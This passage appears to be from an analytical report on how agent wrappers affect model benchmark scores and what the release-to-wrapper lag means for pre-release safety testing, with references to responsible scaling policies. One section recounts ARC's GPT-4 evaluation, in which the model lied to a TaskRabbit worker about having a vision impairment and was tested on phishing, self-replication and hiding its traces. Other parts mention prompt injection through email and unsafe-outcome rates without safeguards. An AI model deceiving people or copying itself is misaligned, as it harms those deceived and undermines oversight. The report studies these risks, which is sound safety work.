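| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 79.8% | 81.7% |

With all three models, GenericAgent, a wrapper designed to use few tokens, scored lowest and Hermes Agent scored highest. This is better evidence of a lasting difference between wrappers than anything Liu and Han found. The weakest model lost the most in GenericAgent, 24 points compared with 10 for the other two. But OpenClaw, which its developers designed as a personal assistant, was within two points of the best with every model. GenericAgent was the cheapest with all three, so some users might accept its lower score.

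A poor match between model and wrapper can lower performance more. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven wrappers with ten models on 274 office and software-team tasks, such as updating records and filing the right documents. For nine models, the best and worst wrappers were 5 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39 points.

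One simple reason for the gap was that Qwen kept calling a tool named "read" or "read_file", which OpenCode has and Goose doesn't. Other models used the command line to open text files in Goose. Qwen's failed calls affected 33 of the 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, too few to explain the whole gap. In other cases, Qwen eventually got the information it needed and made the right decisions but never wrote the files the task required.

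The same model and wrapper can do well in one study and badly in another. OpenCode was the best of seven wrappers for Qwen3.8-27B in Harness-Bench, but it trailed the other two wrappers by 8 to 9 points on Liu and Han's larger set of problems. OpenCode ended 34 of Liu and Han's runs because the model's reply hit a length limit, and all but one of those runs failed. Those runs covered 7% of the problems, a share nearly as large as the gap between OpenCode and the other wrappers. In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues set the limit to the maximum each model allowed, which may be why they didn't see these failures. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, OpenCode solved more of them, but the improvement could have been chance.

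### Training for one wrapper or for many

If models increasingly learn agent work in training, a developer's own wrapper might have an advantage that outsiders can't copy. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, found a large one in a single case. They gave each agent ten hours and one graphics processor to train a small language model to do better on a chosen test. Three models did this both in their developers' wrappers and in OpenCode:

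| Model | Developer's wrapper | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 17.3% |

The small models averaged 7.5% before any training, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max barely improved them when it ran in OpenCode. Rank and colleagues ran it only once there, but its score was 12 points lower than in Codex, OpenAI's own wrapper. That drop is nearly five times the standard deviation of its Codex runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI had made the model specifically for Codex. The differences for Gemini and Claude are small enough to be noise.

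Training a model on one wrapper can make it perform worse in others. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on recorded runs from one wrapper lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while models without that training varied far less. A model can therefore be well trained for an agent loop and still depend on a particular set of tool names.

Newer general-purpose models seem to depend less on their developers' own wrappers. In Harness-Bench, Codex ranked only fifth or sixth of seven wrappers for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models on the general tasks, though it ranked first for two of them on a smaller set involving images and other media. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 76.5% in DeepSeek's wrapper on Claw-SWE-Bench, five points below its score in Hermes Agent. *scBench-Long* (2026), a test of 21 biology tasks, found that GPT-5.4 solved six at least once in the third-party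 wrapper Pi and only one in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight in both Pi and Claude Code. With so few tasks, these results show only that the developers' own wrappers had no consistent advantage.

The broadest check is *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), which ran many models in one common wrapper and compared the results with the scores their developers had published. The common wrapper matched or beat the published score in 61 of 66 cases, so an outsider can nearly always match the results developers get with their own wrappers on these tests. Four of the five exceptions were on SWE-bench Pro, whose public version lets an agent look up future changes to the code.

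Agent training also helps explain why plain agents now do so well. Cheng and colleagues found that their small Qwen model did worse with a sandbox until they trained it inside one. Similarly, Brilliantov and colleagues found that the finished versions of DeepSeek V4 gained more from a coding-agent environment than the earlier previews had. They conclude that this kind of training replaces much of what elaborate wrappers used to provide. The evidence is only suggestive, because a finished model differs from its preview in other ways too.

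### Long and unfamiliar tasks

Most of these studies test agents on fixing bugs in existing projects, which is probably also the task developers train for most. A wrapper can matter more on other tasks. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on ten models. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same in both. On ProgramBench, where an agent gets a working program and has to write its source code from scratch, the two strongest models gained 7 to 9 points from OpenCode, while weaker models showed no consistent gain.

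| Wrapper on ProgramBench | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9% | 45.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent with five kinds of addition | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| OpenCode | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Code | 52.3% | 52.8% |

The second row shows a wrapper that Hu and colleagues built to find out which features help. Task-specific subagents, which study the original program's behaviour and compare the copy with it, added the most, about 4 to 6 points. Proper tools for reading and editing files added about 4. Condensing the conversation to save space lowered the score by 4 to 5 points, presumably because it discarded requirements the agent still needed.

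In individual runs, the additions changed how the agent tested the program it was copying. When copying jq, a program for processing structured data, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times without covering its main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In the improved wrapper, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. When copying a calendar program, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before starting to write, and its copy scored 62%. In the improved wrapper, it ran the original 45 times before starting to write, and its copy scored 75%.

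These gains can be reconciled with Brilliantov and colleagues' finding that extra machinery added nothing on day-long tasks, because they built their plain agent on OpenCode, the wrapper that Hu and colleagues chose as their complex one. Both results fit a pattern in which file tools and a well-made loop help on long projects, and adding layers of planning and coordination helps little. Hu and colleagues' subagents are the exception, though those subagents supplied a method for one particular kind of task.

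Hu and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have exaggerated the value of a fuller wrapper. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in a small Qwen model, it lost 11 points with mini-SWE-agent and none with the other two wrappers. That loss was only about five problems, so it is weak evidence.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested an agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games that agents play without being told the rules. The agent used Codex with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and had the same code and tools for every kind of task. In one version, Rodionov changed a single instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it had difficulty. A small program then restated the goal and prompted the agent to continue, without giving advice about the game. This raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and how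 long it reasoned. The same change made little difference on ordinary command-line tasks.

An agent that Rodionov designed specifically for these games still did better, even with the newer model. It had no extra information about the rules, but it organised its work by level and attempt, and its program restarted a lost game automatically. The general agent's instructions already included the option to restart, but when Rodionov had a program do it instead, the agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap. Evidently, an agent can have a procedure in its instructions without following it reliably, and a few lines of code can make up for that. However, the better results used more tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from more computing.

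### What outsiders still have to discover

For code repair, the usefulness lag after a new model release now seems close to the connection lag. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code, and it came within one problem of its usual score on 45 hard problems. Removing the file-editing tools or the command line also changed the score by at most one problem. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one wrapper, which found no significant improvement with a fixed model, although token use nearly doubled. A third-party developer who stopped improving a good wrapper in 2025 would have lost very little performance on this kind of work, as long as the wrapper could still connect to new models.

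Programmers building the first wrappers in 2023 had to work out what a loop should look like, which tools to offer and how to present the results, with models that had little or no training for any of it. Since then, developers have trained models to use the kind of loop that ReAct and SWE-agent helped to establish, so a new model is already trained for a design that third parties have. The remaining work is mostly avoiding faults that reduce performance, such as a missing tool, a short output limit or a badly formatted patch. A programmer can fix faults like these in hours once somebody notices them.

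On a task such as ARC-AGI-3, the usefulness lag still includes the time someone needs to find a procedure that works, because the model doesn't yet follow one reliably by itself. The same may be true of the long desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where agents forget constraints and skip final checks. The search time depends on who is looking and how easily they can tell a good result from a bad one.

Programs can now do part of that search. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a method that automatically improves a wrapper without changing the model. It raised GLM-5's score from 42.9% to 57.1% on command-line tasks not used to make the improvements. On SWE-bench Verified, where models already do well with a simple loop, the corresponding rise was only from 48.5% to 50.0%. The method needs tasks that software can score, so it would help less with work such as an expenses claim, where a person may have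 to decide whether the result is right.

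## What the lag means for tests made before release

A safety test examines a model in a particular wrapper, with its tools and limits. Testers who give a model a command line but no email account may learn whether it can break into a computer, but not what it would do if a stranger emailed it instructions. If an outside programmer adds an email account a month later, the old result may no longer hold, even though the model hasn't changed.

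A single test setting can affect a model's score as much as a tool can. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could turn 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and the model scored 5.5%. But the test cut off each attempt after 300 turns, a limit that customers don't face. The model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

The result of a pre-release test may also have to hold for years. Customers could use GPT-4 through the API until 23 October 2026, more than three and a half years after its release. Its original testers would have had to anticipate wrappers that nobody built until 2025.

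### What testers tried with GPT-4

According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the company gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

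ARC put GPT-4 in a loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program could earn money, copy itself and make itself more robust when running on a rented cloud computer with a little money and access to a model API. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source model on a new server and hiding traces on the current one. In the best-known task, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has since argued that people gave the model more hints than OpenAI described.

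ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself, but it had tested only early versions and could not fine-tune them. The released version could take in more text and was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions, and wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge these risks reliably.

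AutoGPT came out 16 days after GPT-4, but ARC had already used an agent loop and copies of the model, two of AutoGPT's most striking features. The short lag therefore doesn't mean that outsiders quickly overtook the testers. The larger gap in ARC's testing was that it had not covered the released model. ARC's conclusion probably held anyway, since AutoGPT also did badly on long tasks.

Another of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to a chemistry toolkit that could search the literature, look up molecules, plan a synthesis and check whether a supplier sold a compound. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model found alternatives that the tester could buy. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the tester received the compound at home. Someone could have used the same method starting from a dangerous compound. OpenAI concluded that powerful systems need testing in context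 and a margin of safety. It also expected outside applications to solve harder problems than the model could alone.

By 2024 OpenAI was using outsiders' wrappers in some of its own tests. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a score of 19% on SWE-bench with the best public wrappers of the time. Better wrappers may soon follow, because GPT-4o's results on such problems varied widely between wrappers. On tasks related to self-replication, GPT-4o had suitable tools and completed some of the steps, but it succeeded in none of 100 trials. If the trials were alike and independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and outsiders can make far more than 100 attempts.

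### Margins and retests

Anthropic tried to plan for later improvements when it adopted its *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* in September 2023. It promised to test models with the best wrappers, tools and prompts it knew of. It would repeat the tests every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning, and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that also counts better training methods.

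Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute between the level that triggered an alarm and the level it considered dangerous. If a model fell just short of the alarm and Anthropic then trained it with almost four times as much effective compute before the next test, the remaining margin would be about 1.5 (6 divided by 4). A new wrapper equivalent to more than a 1.5-fold increase in compute would use that up, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the additions they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase. A model tested just before release would keep the full sixfold margin. Only improvements made after the test would reduce the margin, because the result already reflects the wrappers included in it.

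One sample task required the model to write a worm, a program that spreads between computers, and put a working agent on each machine it reached. The model had no access to the software that was running it, so it would have had to write a replacement wrapper.

If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the margin would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

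Anthropic did not always follow these rules. In the first year, it finished one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024, it extended the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. It also dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet predict the right size with confidence.

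A longer interval between tests gives a wrapper more time to spread before the next one. OpenClaw, for example, became popular within 83 days of its first commit. If the start date of the schedule were random, testing every three months would have had about a 91% chance of including a test in that period, and testing every six months about 46%. A longer interval could still be worthwhile if it allows more careful tests.

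Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A popular new third-party wrapper does not require one, so months could pass before the next report.

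The consequences of a bad result are also less automatic than they once were. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't have adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't commit to following its own industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

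Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misaligned behaviour is less likely in outside use than inside the company. If so, the most important wrappers for that risk are the ones Anthropic's own staff use, which the company can test before deployment. Testing those wrappers doesn't help with deliberate misuse, where an attacker chooses the wrapper.

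GovAI traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to company policies like Anthropic's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a rule about later wrappers. By most accounts, companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their riskiest models with tools and scaffolding that match the expected use, and to leave a margin for improvements after release. They also agree to update their risk assessment if new tools or uses undermine it, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. But a developer has to notice a new wrapper before it can reassess the risk, and noticing is easier when requests go through its own API than when people run a downloaded model on their own hardware.

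### GPT-6 Astra without its usual protections

A developer can't test a wrapper that doesn't exist yet, but it can test how a model behaves without the protections in its own products. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. It ran several companies' models in a generic computer-use wrapper based on tools available in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. The test left out two protections OpenAI's products normally provide: Auto-review, which can block an agent's proposed action, and a policy of asking the user to confirm certain actions.

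OpenAI had selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so failure should be much rarer in ordinary use. These rates of unsafe outcomes appear to come from that test:

| Model | Generic wrapper | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

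In OpenAI's coding agent, auto-review removed about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsafe outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Moving Sol to a third-party wrapper could therefore remove most of its protection, while Astra's safety depends much less on the wrapper. OpenAI's monitoring can also stop Astra tasks sent through the API, so users keep that safeguard when they switch wrappers.

The comparison between companies is less certain. OpenAI designed the test, and it notes that the companies' own safeguards and computer tools still differed. It also says that users of its coding agent never encounter the version without confirmations. Users of third-party wrappers might, so the result is useful here. A wrapper such as OpenClaw can be riskier than a generic one, because it may give a model stored passwords and an inbox that strangers can write to.

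### Two arguments about a short lag

The argument that a short lag is dangerous can be called the obsolescence argument:

1. A test before release shows how a model behaves with the tools that testers gave it.
2. When the lag is short, outsiders add different tools within days or weeks.
3. Developers need months to notice the change, retest the model and add protections.
4. By then, outsiders have added more tools or moved to a newer model.
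5. People therefore spend much of their time using models in setups from which nobody has had time to learn.

The early-warning argument reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. Some problems with a tool appear only once many people use it.
2. More capable models can do more harm when these problems occur.
3. Models keep improving while a tool is unavailable.
4. A tool that arrives early therefore reveals its problems on weak models, while a late one reveals them on strong models.
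5. Developers and users fix the problems they see before stronger models arrive.
6. A short lag therefore reduces the total harm.

People often call the build-up in the early-warning argument a capability overhang, in which a model is already capable of something dangerous but nobody has yet given it the means to do it.

ARC's work on GPT-4 weakens the second premise of the obsolescence argument. Outsiders can move quickly without adding anything that testers haven't tried. The early-warning argument depends most on its fifth premise, since seeing a problem early helps little if nobody fixes it.

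Its second premise is also only partly right. Astra is more capable than Sol but caused about a ninth as many unsafe outcomes in the generic wrapper. Waiting for a stronger model can therefore reduce accidents, if its developer has also trained it to be more careful. But the wait would help an attacker with a suitable wrapper, because Astra without its production safeguards scored 39.0% on the recent Chrome flaws, far above either of Sol's scores.

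### Screen control

Screen control had the timing recommended in the early-warning argument. Outsiders had a wrapper within weeks of getting image access, but models took more than two years to match people on short desktop tasks. Developers had that time to study agents' mistakes while the agents were too clumsy to do much damage.

It is unclear how much they learned from public use. Sol came out more than two and a half years after the first of these wrappers and still had an unsafe outcome in 22% of OpenAI's adversarial tasks. Two months later, Astra's rate was 2.4%. This rapid drop suggests that OpenAI's training mattered more than long public experience with weak agents, although that experience may have influenced the training.

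The obsolescence argument is factually correct here, but the harm was smaller than it implies. OpenAI had explicitly left image input out of GPT-4's system card, so the tests described there could not cover a model that looked at a screen and clicked. OpenAI assessed image input separately in September 2023, before programmers could use it through the API. Even if that assessment missed something about screen control, the wrappers worked too badly at first for the omission to matter much. The danger from an outdated test depends more on how long after release wrappers become useful than on when the first one appears.

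### Always-on agents

OpenClaw is a better example for the obsolescence argument, because testing its parts separately could miss the danger of combining them. A model might handle a stranger's email safely when it has no access to anything worth stealing, and handle passwords safely when strangers can't write to it. OpenClaw combined both kinds of access with a timer that starts the agent when its user is away. Testers can't try every such combination, since ten optional tools can be switched on or off in 1,024 ways, not counting changes to prompts or time limits.

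OpenClaw could also support the early-warning argument, as an example of a long lag. Its main parts dated from 2023, but by the time it spread, models had become much better at carrying out long tasks, including any that an attacker might hide in an email.

However, an earlier assistant might not have led anyone to fix these problems. OpenAI already knew about prompt injection in 2023, and the attack still worked on OpenClaw about three years later. Few people would have used an assistant built on the weak and expensive models of 2023 long enough to reveal its other problems.

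Both arguments can apply to OpenClaw because the lag starts at a different date in each. In the obsolescence argument, it starts at a model's release, and OpenClaw appeared within hours of Claude Opus 4.5. In the early-warning argument, it starts when models can use an affordance well, which for an always-on assistant was probably sometime in 2025. Both lags are much shorter than the age of OpenClaw's parts, so OpenClaw is weaker evidence of an overhang than it first appears.

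Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. This delay gives testers more time, which addresses the third premise of the obsolescence argument. But if Anthropic keeps training models during the pause, its next public model could be a larger jump in capability, and outsiders would already have mature wrappers that they could probably connect to it within days.

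### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could test the obsolescence argument by rerunning a model's original safety tests with the best wrappers available one, three and six months later. Results that crossed a danger threshold would support the argument, while results that barely changed would count against it. For code repair, the existing evidence points against the argument, since Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in a year-old version of Claude Code as in the current one. But that comparison involved ordinary programming and didn't give the model access to anything new, such as an inbox, so it is weak evidence about always-on agents.

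To test the early-warning argument, researchers would need records of when each problem first appeared in public, when developers fixed it, and how capable the best models were on both dates. The argument would be stronger if developers usually fixed problems before models could do serious harm. Prompt injection has persisted, which counts against the argument so far, but one problem may not be typical. Researchers could also compare serious incidents per user between tools that arrived early and those that arrived late. Raw counts would be misleading because OpenClaw attracted far more users than the first screen-control programs did.

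A more direct experiment would put the same new wrapper around an older model and a newer one, then count accidents and successful attacks separately. If both rose with the newer model, delay would be harmful. If accidents fell while attacks rose, as the results for Sol and Astra suggest, it might be better to let outsiders build wrappers early but restrict the most dangerous uses. Researchers need access to old models for such experiments, and since October 2026 they have been unable to run them on GPT-4 through OpenAI's API.
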